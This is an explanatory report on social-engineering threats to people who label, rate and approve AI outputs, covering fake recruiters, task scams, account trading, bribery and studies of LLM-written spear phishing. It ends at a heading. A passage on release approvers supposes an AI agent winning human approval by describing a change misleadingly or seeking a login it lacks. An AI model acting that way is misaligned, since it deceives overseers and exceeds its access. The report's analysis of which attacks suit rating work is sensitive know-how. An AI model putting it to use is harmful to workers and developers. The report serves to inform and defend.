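# Social-Engineering Attacks on the People Who Label, Grade and Approve AI Outputs

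## Who labels, grades and approves AI outputs, and what can an attacker get from them?

AI developers depend on human judgement at several points between raw data and a published product. People write and sort the examples a model learns from, and score its answers both to improve it and to measure how good it is. Others decide whether a piece of code or the finished model can be released to the public. All of them can be targets of social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring someone into giving access, information or approval. Published incident reports describe in detail such attacks on the people who approve software releases, and increasingly describe attacks on data workers. There is little public evidence about attempts to corrupt the ratings themselves, and most claims about them are inferred from how the work is organised.

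A labeller writes, sorts or annotates the data a developer uses to train a model. A rater scores or compares model outputs, for training or for evaluation. A release approver must consent before a team publishes code or a model. The same contractor may do both labelling and rating, writing example questions one week and grading chatbot conversations the next. Release approvers use different tools and have far fewer colleagues.

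### Labellers and raters

Few labellers and raters work directly for the company whose model they improve. According to Runyon's *Human layer of AI*, some are on staff at an AI developer, some work for an outsourcing firm, and many are independent contractors who pick up tasks on an online platform and are paid per task. This report calls both outsourcing firms and platforms data-labelling companies, because both recruit and manage labellers and raters for AI developers. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva counted at least 30 such companies working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, including 18 for Amazon, and considers the list incomplete because it relies on public sources. GlobalLogic, a contractor on Google projects, in turn gets some of its workers from at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*,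 a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group.

Most labellers are between 18 and 30 and live in low-wage countries, according to research by the sociologist Antonio Casilli that AFP reported. A better-paid market for specialists has also developed. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, hires doctors, lawyers, social workers and poets to write and grade material in their own fields. It took on over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

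One of them appears under the pseudonym Katya in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese text of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine. Her offer came by email and required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and long lists of criteria for an ideal answer. Other workers then checked the results. Managers referred to the client only as "the client". The project stopped after two days, and some days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Her next offer, to grade conversations between a chatbot and real users, came on a Sunday, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed.

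In *I Work in Hollywood*, Fowler (2026) counts 20 such contracts on five platforms in eight months. On the first day she describes, she passed a background check, installed several apps, joined chat channels and payment portals, and found a video room where five unseen people were available all day to help anyone who was confused. Then she read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, consulted a rule book known as the "bible", and marked the chat a success or a failure.

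This work is usually timed. Of the 160 US data workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed between April and July 2025, 69% had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks to appear. Nearly a third had been suspended, mostly without pay, and only 14% found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted dissatisfied workers, but reporting from other countries describes the same combination of haste, idle waiting and fear of suspension.

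Who a worker can ask for help varies widely. Fowler had her video room. A communications expert in bianet's *Humans in the machine* had a Slack channel where team leads rarely answered, and some had "No DMs!" on their profiles. Contractors there worried that they would lose their jobs if they missed a midnight update. Runyon notes that platform workers often have no clear and trusted point of contact.

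Workers also generally don't know who they are working for. Contractors told AlgorithmWatch, for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that Outlier, a subsidiary of the data-labelling company Scale AI, gives its clients and projects code names and forbids staff to discuss their guesses about them. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that Kenyan labellers on Remotasks did not even know that Scale AI owned the platform. This secrecy protects the developer's plans, but it also leaves workers with no way to judge whether a message really comes from the client.

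Genuine offers also look a lot like fraud. The job advertisement that led Katya to Mercor "seemed like yet another scam job offer", according to the English passage on beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. She closed the page when it asked for her camera, but came back some weeks later because she needed the money. Mint traces part of the suspicion to Mercor's $250 referral bonuses, which flooded LinkedIn with postings. An unknown sender, a sudden deadline and a request to install software are warning signs in most offices, but in this trade they can all come from the real employer.

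### How ratings enter a model

Kirn Gill II, a rater on Google products, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he sees results from two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them. Chatbot raters compare answers in much the same way. Preference data are the records of which of two or more outputs a rater judged better.

In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses these records to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The developer fits the scores to match the raters' choices as closely as possible, assuming that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot, by trial and error, so that its answers score higher. Other methods skip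 the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs. Either way, each rating is evidence of what a good answer looks like in general, so it also affects answers that no human will ever read. This gives attackers a reason to corrupt ratings, but because each rating is only one piece of evidence among many thousands, a single bad one usually has little effect.

### Release approvers

Much of the software that AI developers build on is open source and kept in shared repositories on sites such as GitHub. Someone who wants to change the code files a pull request, which is a proposed code change. A maintainer decides which changes enter the project. Maintainers typically look through new requests and bug reports, read the changed lines, wait for automatic tests, ask the contributor questions in a comment thread and merge what seems sound. From time to time, they publish a new version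 by building it and uploading it to a registry such as PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Other people's computers then download it, often automatically.

Some maintainers do this on a company's payroll and others unpaid, in the evenings. They work from a queue that anyone with an account can add to, not from tasks assigned by a manager. Maintainers of a large project have colleagues to consult, but a small project may have a single maintainer who knows most contributors only by their account names. Inside an AI company, the approver is more likely to be an engineer or manager who can call a security team. They read test results and sign off before the company opens access to a model or uploads its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

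### Impersonation, pretext and phishing

A typical deception may combine impersonation, a pretext and phishing. Impersonation is posing as a person or organisation the target trusts, such as a rater's team lead on Slack. A pretext is an invented story that makes the attacker's request seem normal, such as a claim that the company must check a labeller's identity again before it can pay her. Phishing is a deceptive message meant to make the target reveal a login, run a file or take another harmful step, such as an email that sends a maintainer to a fake copy of the registry's sign-in page. Social engineering also covers cases with no false identity, as when a contributor using his own name badgers a tired maintainer into accepting a change without reading it.

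### Four things an attacker may want

The most obvious things fraudsters can get from workers are money and identity documents. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* explains that opening an account on a platform such as Outlier requires a name, an address, a phone number, an identity document and tax details. Because pay depends on the country of registration, workers elsewhere buy accounts registered in Europe and North America, and the traders who sell them need residents' papers to open more. Fraudsters can therefore use a labeller's documents both for ordinary identity theft and to supply this trade. They also cheat would-be buyers. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a buyer, paid a seller $100 and got no account.

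Confidential material from an AI developer would interest spies working for rival companies or states. Rating instructions reveal what the developer wants its model to do and which faults it is trying to fix. Labelling companies handle a lot of this material. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, drawing on Business Insider's reporting, says that Scale AI kept client projects in public Google Docs, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google. Anyone with the link could read them, so no deception was needed. Google evidently considers such material sensitive, since it cut ties with Scale AI after Meta announced that it would buy 49% of the company. Silva writes that Google reportedly did so to keep Meta away from Google's strategy, priorities and data.

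These workers are not hard to find. Pulitzer Center reporters investigating the platform Mindrift located its workers through Reddit threads, Facebook comments, LinkedIn searches and WhatsApp groups, which an attacker could also use. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether the trade in accounts could let malicious actors reach sensitive material, the company did not answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it deactivates accounts it finds suspicious.

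Changing labels or ratings would help a saboteur, such as a competitor who wants the model to be worse or a political group that wants it to answer certain questions in a certain way. Bad ratings also arise without sabotage. According to Mint, Mercor has caught contractors using AI to critique the AI, and a developer looking only at the data might struggle to tell laziness from sabotage.

An approved release attracts the widest range of attackers. Malicious code in a popular package runs on the machines of everyone who installs it, which is useful to password thieves, spies and saboteurs. Getting a release approved may also be useful to an AI agent, a system in which a model takes actions such as editing files, sending messages or opening pull requests. An agent whose task is to get a change accepted may need a human to approve it, and could get that approval by describing the change misleadingly,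 even without malice. It might seek a login it lacks for the same reason, so an agent could end up pursuing any of the four prizes except, probably, the worker's money.

### One victim or many

If an attacker sends a false message to 100 raters, and each independently has a 2% chance of believing it (an illustrative figure, not a measured one), the attacker has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of deceiving at least one. One is enough for a spy who wants instructions that every rater on the project can open. A fraudster profits from each victim separately and can expect two on average.

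If a saboteur needs ten of the hundred raters to mark answers the wrong way, the same 2% chance of deceiving each rater gives a chance of roughly 1 in 29,000 of deceiving ten or more. The figure of ten is also illustrative, since the share that suffices has to be found through experiments on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of wrong or harmful examples in training data. Those ten would also have to keep marking answers the wrong way, task after task, while other workers review what they submit.

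This calculation assumes that raters are fooled independently of one another, but raters on one project read the same channel and follow the same rule book. If a single false announcement had a 2% chance of convincing all hundred raters and otherwise convinced none, the chance of fooling at least one would fall from 87% to 2%, but the chance of fooling all of them would rise from almost zero to 2%. Changing the ratings usually requires fooling many raters, so a saboteur would do better to target whoever writes their instructions, or edit the instructions directly. Some of the Scale AI files that TechRepublic describes could be edited as well as read.

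Approving a release often takes one person. If a project requires two, and each independently has the same 2% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling both is 0.04%. But an attacker who targets a particular project cannot try a hundred strangers, and has every reason to spend as long as it takes to fool its one or two approvers. A contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, spent more than two years earning trust before planting a backdoor.

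## How do impersonation, pretexts and urgency work, and which methods carry over?

The calculations above assume a 2% chance of fooling a rater, which is lower than the rates researchers have measured. In the experiments described below, between about 3% and 79% of people clicked a link in a fake email, although one click helps an attacker far less than a rater who follows a false instruction for weeks. The rate depends heavily on how well the story fits the reader, and attackers do much of their work before they send anything.

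### The stages of an attack

Attackers usually work through five stages. They learn who the target is and whose instructions the target follows, make contact under a suitable identity, earn some trust, ask for what they want and then try to delay discovery.

*An Evaluation of Social Engineering with Open AI Tools* (Matecas, Kieseberg and Tjoa, 2025) describes a fraud in Hong Kong that contains all five. In early 2024 a finance worker received an email, apparently from his company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He suspected phishing. Then he joined a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues whose voices he recognised, dropped his doubts and sent $25 million. The fraudsters had faked everyone else on the call by altering publicly available videos. They made the request before they had won his trust. The demand for secrecy probably served as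 cover, since it gave him a reason not to ask anyone else.

The trust-building stage varies most in length. The XZ Utils attacker spent years on it. A newly hired rater such as Katya may trust an attacker as much within an hour, because her job requires her to take instructions from people she has never met. Rating work also makes an attack easier to hide. Projects stop without notice, so a manager who disappears causes little surprise, and a worker who has signed a secrecy agreement may hesitate to tell an outsider about an odd request.

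### Why people comply

The psychologist Robert Cialdini studied salespeople undercover and grouped their techniques into six principles: reciprocity, consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. Wilson and his colleagues replicated hundreds of scams on unsuspecting people for a BBC television series, returning the money afterwards. In *Understanding Scam Victims* (2011), he and Stajano, a security researcher, drew seven principles from the victims' behaviour, and these overlap heavily with Cialdini's. They acknowledge that the scams were not a controlled experiment, so their work is better at explaining why scams succeed than at measuring how often they do.

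Authority works because people learn from childhood to obey certain roles without checking each order. In one of the televised scams, a jeweller handed a necklace and cash to a fake policeman who said he needed them as evidence. Stajano and Wilson argue that an organisation must let staff challenge the people who give them orders if it wants those orders checked, and must not blame staff who obey a fraudster if it wants unquestioning obedience. Many rating projects do neither. Team leads discourage direct messages, the client is unnamed, and nobody tells workers whether asking a question will count against them.

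People under time pressure tend to take the first answer that seems good enough instead of comparing the options. Scarcity, also on Cialdini's list, has a similar effect because an offer that will soon be gone leaves little time for checking. But a deadline alone does not guarantee success. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers why they found certain phishing emails convincing or suspicious. Of the 82 mentions of urgency, 43 were reasons to find the email convincing and 39 were reasons to find it suspicious.

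Threats seem to work better when they concern a loss the reader already fears. In a field experiment by Goel, Williams and Dincelli, which *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises, 7,225 undergraduates received imitation phishing emails in eight versions. The version that threatened their course registration drew clicks from 37.3%, against an average of 13.3% for all versions. The equivalent for raters would be a false warning of account suspension, which really happens to them, often without explanation. No published experiment has tested such a warning on raters.

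Social proof is the tendency to treat other people's behaviour as evidence that something is safe. Street gamblers exploit it by surrounding a rigged card game with accomplices who pretend to win. Online, one person can pose as all the accomplices by using sock puppets, which are false accounts presented as independent people. A rating project's chat channel may hold several hundred strangers, so a newcomer cannot easily tell whether the people who confirm an instruction are colleagues.

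Reciprocity is the wish to return a favour. Stajano and Wilson add kindness, since people will often help a stranger who has done nothing for them. Many intrusions into computer systems rely on this helpfulness. It may matter more for maintainers, who answer strangers' questions as part of the job, than for raters, who seldom hear from outsiders. The evidence for Cialdini's other principles is uneven. In another field experiment listed in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, with 2,624 students, appeals to consistency, the wish to act in line with earlier commitments, had no effect.

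Two of Stajano and Wilson's principles have no exact counterpart in Cialdini's list, and both apply well to data work. The need and greed principle is that people chasing what they want are distracted from everything else. Their example is a woman so absorbed in finding a job that she never suspects the recruitment agency, and fake recruiters have used the same weakness against data workers. The dishonesty principle is that victims who have done something forbidden will not report the fraudster who took part in it. A worker cheated while buying a platform account, as AlgorithmWatch's undercover reporters were, could hardly complain to the platform. A rater who lets a chatbot do her tasks would also find it hard to report someone who found out and demanded a favour.

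### How well AI-written phishing works

Spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a message for one particular person, used to take skilled labour, but language models have made it easy. According to the review *SoK* (2025), phishing written by models often combines more principles of influence than phishing written by people, which leans on authority and scarcity.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared personalized and generic phishing emails sent to 7,741 employees of a German university. For the personalized emails, a program searched for each email address online and read the first five results. One language model extracted the information about the target, a second wrote a short profile, and a third chose a plausible sender from a set of invented academics and wrote the email. The researchers sent these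 emails to 3,310 people. For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote to 100 others, and had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write each email. The remaining staff received one of two generic emails, either a password message written by people or a survey invitation written by a model.

In the other main experiment, which was much smaller, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, to four groups. The study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, appeared in a journal in 2026.

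| Type of email | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing (control) | 4.1% written by people, 3.7% by a model | 12% |
| Personalised by a model | 10.0% | 54% |
| Written by human experts | 24.2% | 54% |
| Personalised by a model, checked by a person | not tested | 56% |

The gap between 10% and 54% is due in large part to differences between the people in each study. Heiding's participants had volunteered for a study and been told to expect targeted marketing emails. The staff in Czybik's study were warned of a phishing exercise a week before the first email. Heiding's groups also had only about 25 people each, so a single click changes the result by about four percentage points.

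Heiding's tie between model and expert is also limited as evidence that the two write equally well, because the experts sent one email about a research project to their whole group, while the model wrote a new one for each reader. In Czybik's experiment, both the model and the person tailored each email, and the person did more than twice as well. However, the researchers ran fairly small models on their own machines, and stronger ones would probably close some of the gap. In an earlier experiment with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's emails drew clicks from 30–44% of recipients, and emails that people designed using a set of persuasion rules drew clicks from 69–79%.

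Czybik and colleagues report that personalising emails nearly triples the click rate, but a fairer comparison gives a smaller gain. All recipients of the personalised emails had public information online, while most recipients of the generic ones had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, and about 6% of them clicked on average, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the subgroup. The click rate for personalised emails was roughly 1.7 times as high. The people with the longest profiles clicked least. Given more material, the models paraphrased and drifted from the facts, and the emails became vaguer.

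Even the smaller gain is cheap. Czybik's emails cost less than three cents each. Heiding's team took about 34 minutes to research and write one email by hand, while the software did it for about four cents. An attacker with a list of several thousand contractors could afford to send each one an individual email.

Francia and colleagues studied which details make a fake email persuasive. GPT-4o wrote emails using what each participant had said about their work, and the participants, who knew the emails were fake, chose how they would respond. They said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases when the email named only their workplace, and in 43.0% when it also included their job, duties, a coworker and a shared project. The study had no group reading genuine emails, and what people say they would click is a weak guide to what they actually click. Their explanations are more useful. Accurate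 details about their work made an email believable, while a wrong detail or the wrong channel made it suspicious. Of the 62 comments on the medium, 58 counted against the message.

None of these experiments specifically recruited labellers or raters, but they give a way to judge the methods below by asking whether each would look like ordinary work to a rater.

### The general methods in rating work

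Targeted email suits the hiring stage better than daily work. Contractors receive legitimate offers, contracts and requests to install software from strangers. Once they are on a project, their instructions come through a chat channel or task platform, so an emailed rule change would look odd. Secrecy agreements keep project details off the public web, which makes an attacker's research harder, but they also make those details more persuasive. A stranger who knows a project's code name appears to be an insider, because outsiders are not supposed to know it.

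A false instruction in the project chat would appear where workers expect real ones. They have never met the manager named as the sender, and those on piece rates may not be paid for the time it takes to check. The attacker's difficulty is getting into the chat, which requires a stolen account or a contract to work on the project. Companies that hire tens of thousands of people remotely cannot know them all, although most run background or identity checks.

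Fake voice calls, known as voice phishing, have become easier to make. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) refers to recent reports of a rise in attacks in which criminals clone a trusted person's voice and press employees for information or access, sometimes while also contacting them by email and chat. The article is a bank's advice to the public and gives no count of attacks. Cloning has little value against most raters because they have never heard their manager's voice, so any confident stranger would sound as genuine as a clone. But a phone call about a rating project would itself be unusual. Release approvers inside a company are better targets for a cloned voice, since they know their colleagues and take calls from them.

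Attackers may phone a help desk posing as an employee who has lost access, or phone employees posing as the help desk. Heiding and colleagues count the $100 million breach of the casino company MGM among the attacks that exploited people. News reports in 2023, relying partly on people close to the attackers, said that the intruders had found an employee on LinkedIn and phoned the IT help desk posing as that person. Support staff at a data-labelling company face a similar problem with every caller, since they have usually never met the contractor. They can check the identity documents that platforms collect at registration, but a fraudster may have bought copies.

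A fake help desk might work even better, because many raters have nobody reliable to ask. Someone who has waited two days for an answer about a blocked account has good reason to welcome a person who offers one. The attacker's gain would be limited, since a rater's login typically gives access to that rater's own tasks, pay details and the project instructions, but not to the company's wider systems.

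Repeated login prompts work by wearing down the account owner. The attacker already has the password and keeps trying it, which sends one approval request after another to the owner's phone. Uber described such a case in September 2022, in which a contractor refused the requests at first but eventually accepted one. Raters may sign in to a chat service, a payment portal and several task tools in a day, so one more prompt would not stand out. But the attacker needs a working password and would gain only a low-level account from a rater, so the method makes more sense against a maintainer whose login can publish software.

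Staged video meetings carry over to rating work, where attackers do not need deepfakes (artificial videos of real people). The Hong Kong fraudsters had to imitate colleagues their victim knew, but new contractors expect to meet strangers on their first call. Hiring live actors or using convincing software is still an expensive way to reach a single rater. Attackers have more to gain from a release approver, and some have used a staged meeting against the maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package.

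### Bribery and the Coinbase case

Bribery differs from the other methods because the person who takes the money usually knows that something is wrong. It is not social engineering by itself, but it can supply the material for it, as it did at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in 2025.

Criminals paid Coinbase customer-support workers outside the United States for customer records, then posed as Coinbase and persuaded some customers to send them money. They took the data of tens of thousands of customers (Weiss and Roberts, 2025), under 1% of those who trade in a month (SecurityInfoWatch, *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost*, 2025). Coinbase estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million. It promised to reimburse the customers who had lost money (Coinbase, *Protecting Our Customers*, 2025). It refused a $20 million ransom demand and offered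 the same sum as a reward for information leading to an arrest and conviction.

Accounts differ on whether the criminals or the bribed workers took the data. SecurityInfoWatch writes that the criminals obtained the workers' logins and used them to take it. Coinbase said in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which White quotes, that the workers themselves collected information from systems they needed for their jobs. Stronger login security would help against criminals using the workers' logins, but would do little to stop workers from collecting data they can already access.

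According to White, the support workers reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. A bribe worth a full year's pay would have cost the criminals less than that, and they demanded $20 million. The workers' access was also limited. Coinbase says the criminals got no passwords, private keys or direct access to customers' funds, but the records were still enough to make a false support call convincing.

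Outsourced raters resemble these workers in several ways. Many live in low-wage countries, work for a subcontractor and have little reason to be loyal to a client whose name they do not know. Their access is narrower, since most see only tasks and instructions, not customer accounts. A spy could buy a confidential rule book from one of them, much as the Coinbase criminals bought records. A saboteur would have to pay many raters, any of whom could report the offer or keep the money and rate honestly. Secrecy agreements give workers something to lose by selling material, but they offer little protection if hundreds of people can open a document and the company cannot tell who leaked it. No published case shows anyone bribing raters to change their ratings.

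### What carries over

In the table, "documented" means that someone has published a case of the method being used against labellers or raters. "Inferred" means that the method is known from other workplaces and the working condition is known from rating work, but the link between them is reasoned, not documented.

| Method | What helps it in rating work | What hinders it | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
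| Targeted email | Genuine offers come from strangers, with short deadlines and software to install | Project instructions normally arrive by chat | Documented for fake recruiters; inferred for false managers |
| False instruction in project chat | Workers have never met their managers and may lose pay while they check | The attacker needs an account in the workspace | Inferred |
| Threat to suspend an account | Real suspensions come without warning, under unclear rules | Workers may know the platform's usual notices | Inferred |
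| Voice call | Workers do not know their managers' voices | Calls about a project are unusual | Inferred |
| Posing as a worker to the help desk | Support staff have never met the caller | Identity checks; a rater's account opens little | Inferred; reported at MGM |
| Posing as the help desk | Workers often lack a trusted contact and wait long for replies | A rater's account opens little | Inferred; documented against Coinbase customers |
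| Repeated login prompts | Workers sign in to several tools a day | The attacker needs the password first | Inferred; documented at Uber |
| Staged video meeting | New workers expect unfamiliar faces, so no imitation is needed | High effort for one low-level account | Inferred; documented against a finance worker and a maintainer |
| Bribery for confidential material | Low pay, distance and long chains of contractors | Secrecy agreements; narrow access | Inferred; documented for outsourced support staff |
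| Bribery to change ratings | Low pay | The attacker must pay many raters, and any one may report it | Inferred |

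## What has happened to data labellers so far?

Fake recruitment is the only method in the table above with documented cases against data workers. Most warnings about it come from the data-labelling companies whose names the fraudsters use.

### Fake recruiters

Appen, an Australian data-labelling company, claims to have more than a million contributors and runs a platform for them called CrowdGen. Appen writes in CrowdGen's *How do I know if something is a scam?* that it knows of several groups that impersonate it to cheat would-be contributors and employees. It promises never to ask applicants for money, send a cheque before a project starts, or contact anyone over WhatsApp or Zoom. Appen's *Scam Awareness* repeats most of these promises, adds that fraudsters also target businesses, and lists the company's ten genuine websites.

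Checking a message against these pages is difficult because they differ on which email domains are official. According to Appen's page, all official emails come from Appen's own domain, but CrowdGen's page also allows a CrowdGen domain. A new contributor who read only Appen's page would have good reason to delete a genuine email from CrowdGen's domain.

The promise about cheques probably goes back to an older fraud. Appen's *Fraud Alert* describes letters that arrived by post with the company's logo and a cashier's cheque, often for thousands of dollars. The sender told the recipient to deposit the cheque, visit a shop (typically a Walmart) as a "mystery shopper", keep part of the money as a salary and wire the rest abroad. The cheque was fake, and when it bounced the recipient owed the bank the whole amount. Appen does not offer such work, but the fraudsters presumably chose its name because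 it pays members of the public for small evaluation jobs, which made the letters easier to believe.

More recent impostors have moved to LinkedIn. Defined.ai, another data-labelling company, warned in *Employment Scams* (2023) about people posing as its recruiters there. The warning signs it lists include early requests for passport or bank details, application-processing fees, and pressure to reply quickly. But Defined.ai says its real recruiters may also approach candidates on LinkedIn, so an unexpected message is not in itself a warning sign.

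None of these companies reports how many people the impostors approached or how much money they took, and a company might publish such a warning after only a few complaints or after thousands.

Unverified public reports on the Scam Tracker of the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a US consumer organisation, add some detail. One job seeker reported paying a fake Appen $60 for software, supposedly for use on an iMac that the company would send later. The job was a remote wellness position, unrelated to labelling. Another person, writing about "Appen USA Talent", waited for two Teams interviews that never took place, completed an automated assessment and received an offer without speaking to anyone. This applicant noticed only after searching that the real Appen had a different website, with warnings about the fake one.

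The closest match to AI-training work comes from Praveen's blog, a personal site. It describes a recruiter who contacted people on LinkedIn and by text, claimed to represent the data-labelling company DataAnnotation, and offered $25 to $40 an hour for training AI models from home. DataAnnotation has not confirmed the account.

Workers can also mistake a real company for a fraud. In a complaint on BBB Scam Tracker, someone who applied to Outlier describes uploading a California driving licence, linking a bank account, taking the online training and joining a Slack channel. Then the messages stopped, and the applicant had the bank freeze the account and issue a new number. Judging by the complaint, the applicant had gone through the genuine Outlier's sign-up process. A fake recruiter could ask for the same things in the same order, and a worker who had already been through a genuine sign-up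 would find nothing odd in the request.

### Task scams and the official figures

In a task scam, the victim does a fake job for a while before losing any money. The FTC (2024), the US consumer protection agency, describes the usual pattern. An unexpected text or WhatsApp message offers online work but gives few details. The victim then likes videos or rates product images in an app, often in sets of forty, and sees commissions add up on the screen. Many receive small real payments at first. Eventually the fraudsters ask for a deposit before the next set, and the victim pays to avoid losing the displayed commissions, which are fake. Anyone who hesitates may be invited to a group chat, where accomplices pose as experienced workers and describe their success.

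The FTC's figures cover job scams of every kind, so its staff read a random sample of 500 reports from each period to estimate how many were task scams.

| Period | Reported losses to job scams | Task scams as a share of sampled reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $90 million | 0% |
| 2021 | $131 million | 0.6% |
| 2022 | $179 million | 1.6% |
| 2023 | $286 million | 5.6% |
| First half of 2024 | $223 million | 38.8% |

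The FTC multiplied these shares by the total number of job-scam reports and estimated that there were about 5,000 task scams in 2023 and about 20,000 in the first six months of 2024. The 2023 estimate is based on only 28 reports in the sample, so the true share that year could plausibly have been between about 3.6% and 7.6%. That margin is far too small to explain a jump to 38.8%.

The same numbers imply roughly 89,000 job-scam reports of all kinds in 2023 and 52,000 in the first half of 2024, a pace that would raise the yearly total by only about a sixth. The bigger change was in the kind of job scam people reported. Both totals understate the problem because most victims never complain. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government entity or a Better Business Bureau.

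Losses have continued to grow since then. According to Security Point Break (2026), Americans reported $264.2 million in losses from employment fraud to the FBI in 2024 and $362.9 million in 2025, up 37%. Employment fraud ranked ninth by reported losses among the crime types listed by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, but it made up a small part of the nearly $21 billion that people reported losing to online crime that year. In Canada, reported losses rose from $7.3 million in 2022 to $49 million in 2024, and reached $46.5 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Employment Frauds* (2025). There, too, scammers may use the names of real companies in false job offers, and victims make deposits or send cryptocurrency.

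None of these agencies counts AI-training work separately, so the link to labelling is an inference, though a reasonable one. Gizmodo's *Beware Job Offers via Text as FTC Says Task Scams Are Skyrocketing* (2024) suggests that task scams are more tempting now that people really do earn money from small jobs such as labelling AI training data. Rating product images in an app also resembles some labellers' daily work.

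The FTC tells people not to trust anyone who offers to pay them to rate or "like" things online, because honest companies do not do it. This advice is aimed at fake reviews, but a search or chatbot rater who took it literally would have to turn down a genuine job. The FTC's rule against paying to get paid is much more useful to raters, since it matches what Appen and Defined.ai promise.

Fraudsters now also tailor their offers to each recipient. In 2026, people began phoning Doherty Staffing Solutions, an agency in Minneapolis, about job texts it had never sent. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Employment seekers and businesses navigate rise in AI-fueled fake job postings*, impostors had copied the agency's logo, invented a recruiter with AI-generated photographs, and used information from the internet to match the offers to people's job interests. They wanted Social Security and bank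 account numbers. The offers were not for labelling work, but data-labelling companies recruit in much the same way, remotely and from people who have never seen an office. Doherty found out because applicants could reach someone by phone. A platform whose support staff seldom reply might take longer to notice.

Marti DeLiema, a University of Minnesota researcher who studies fraud victims, told the newspaper that people with an unmet need, such as a need for work, are more open to offers they see online. This is close to Stajano and Wilson's "need and greed" principle, and it applies to many labellers between projects.

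Fake recruiters may seek identity documents more often than money. ConsumerAffairs' *Think that job offer is real?* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,012 American adults who had applied for a job in the past year. Of the 55% who said a fake recruiter had targeted them, 42% had been asked for an identity document or Social Security number. Ten per cent had lost money, and 17% reported misuse of their identity or of an online account. Cloaked, the privacy company that ran the survey, gains from alarm about personal data, and respondents may have mistaken some clumsy but genuine recruiters for fakes. Even so, many of the fraudsters seem to have wanted identity documents, which have a ready market in data work.

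### The trade in labellers' accounts

AlgorithmWatch's reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, found that market through a Facebook post promising more than $1,000 a week. The post led to a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members called "Remotask Accounts", which took its name from Outlier's sister company Remotasks but had no apparent connection to it. Other Facebook posts offered accounts on CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. The reporters joined the group as "Bartolome", a man with a Spanish surname and phone number, and tried both buying and selling accounts.

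Bartolome, as a possible lender, heard from a trader with a Kenyan number who called himself Felix. Felix wanted to open an Outlier account in the name of someone in Spain, to use himself or perhaps to sell. He asked for Bartolome's address, phone number and other personal details, and began the registration. When Outlier then asked Bartolome to upload a photo of his identity document, the reporters broke off contact.

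As a buyer, Bartolome dealt with "Rehan", who offered an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. Rehan asked for $70, then another $30, then another $50. The reporters stopped after the second payment and never received a login. At the promised rate, a buyer would have earned back the original $70 in two hours, so it is unclear why Rehan would sell the account instead of working on it. The account may not have existed, or Rehan may have wanted the money right away because platforms shut traded accounts quickly.

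In a second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian account holder advertising for someone to do his work for 40% of the account's earnings. A man in India offered to let Tudor use an Indian Outlier account for $25, although few people want those because Indian pay rates are so low. The other six people Tudor spoke to were in Kenya, where Remotasks had employed many workers before it shut down there in March 2024. One called 40% "not bad" but said the Canadian owner of another account gave him half.

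If an account paid $35 an hour and the person doing the work got 40%, they would earn $14 and the owner, who does none of the work, would keep $21. Both have a reason to keep the arrangement quiet. The worker may also be skilled. One of the Kenyans offered maths, chemistry and biology, and another had apparently been working on an Italian account until the project ended.

The evidence about scale is much weaker. Felix said he obtained ten accounts a day, or more than 3,600 a year, but he was trying to recruit Bartolome and had good reason to exaggerate. A man calling himself Mugo, who claimed to lead a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He may have exaggerated too, although people who want work seldom boast about having accounts blocked. The WhatsApp group's 1,000 members must include buyers, onlookers and at least one reporter. An American student in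 Germany who works for Outlier gave some outside support, saying that the company had begun to ban significantly more people and to investigate the Facebook groups.

Bird and Schepers documented traders who seek European identities, workers who offer to use other people's accounts, and a seller who took money and delivered nothing. They did not obtain a working account or watch anyone use one, though two of the Kenyan workers sent images as proof. It is not known how many Outlier tasks people complete under someone else's name.

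### The person who lends an identity

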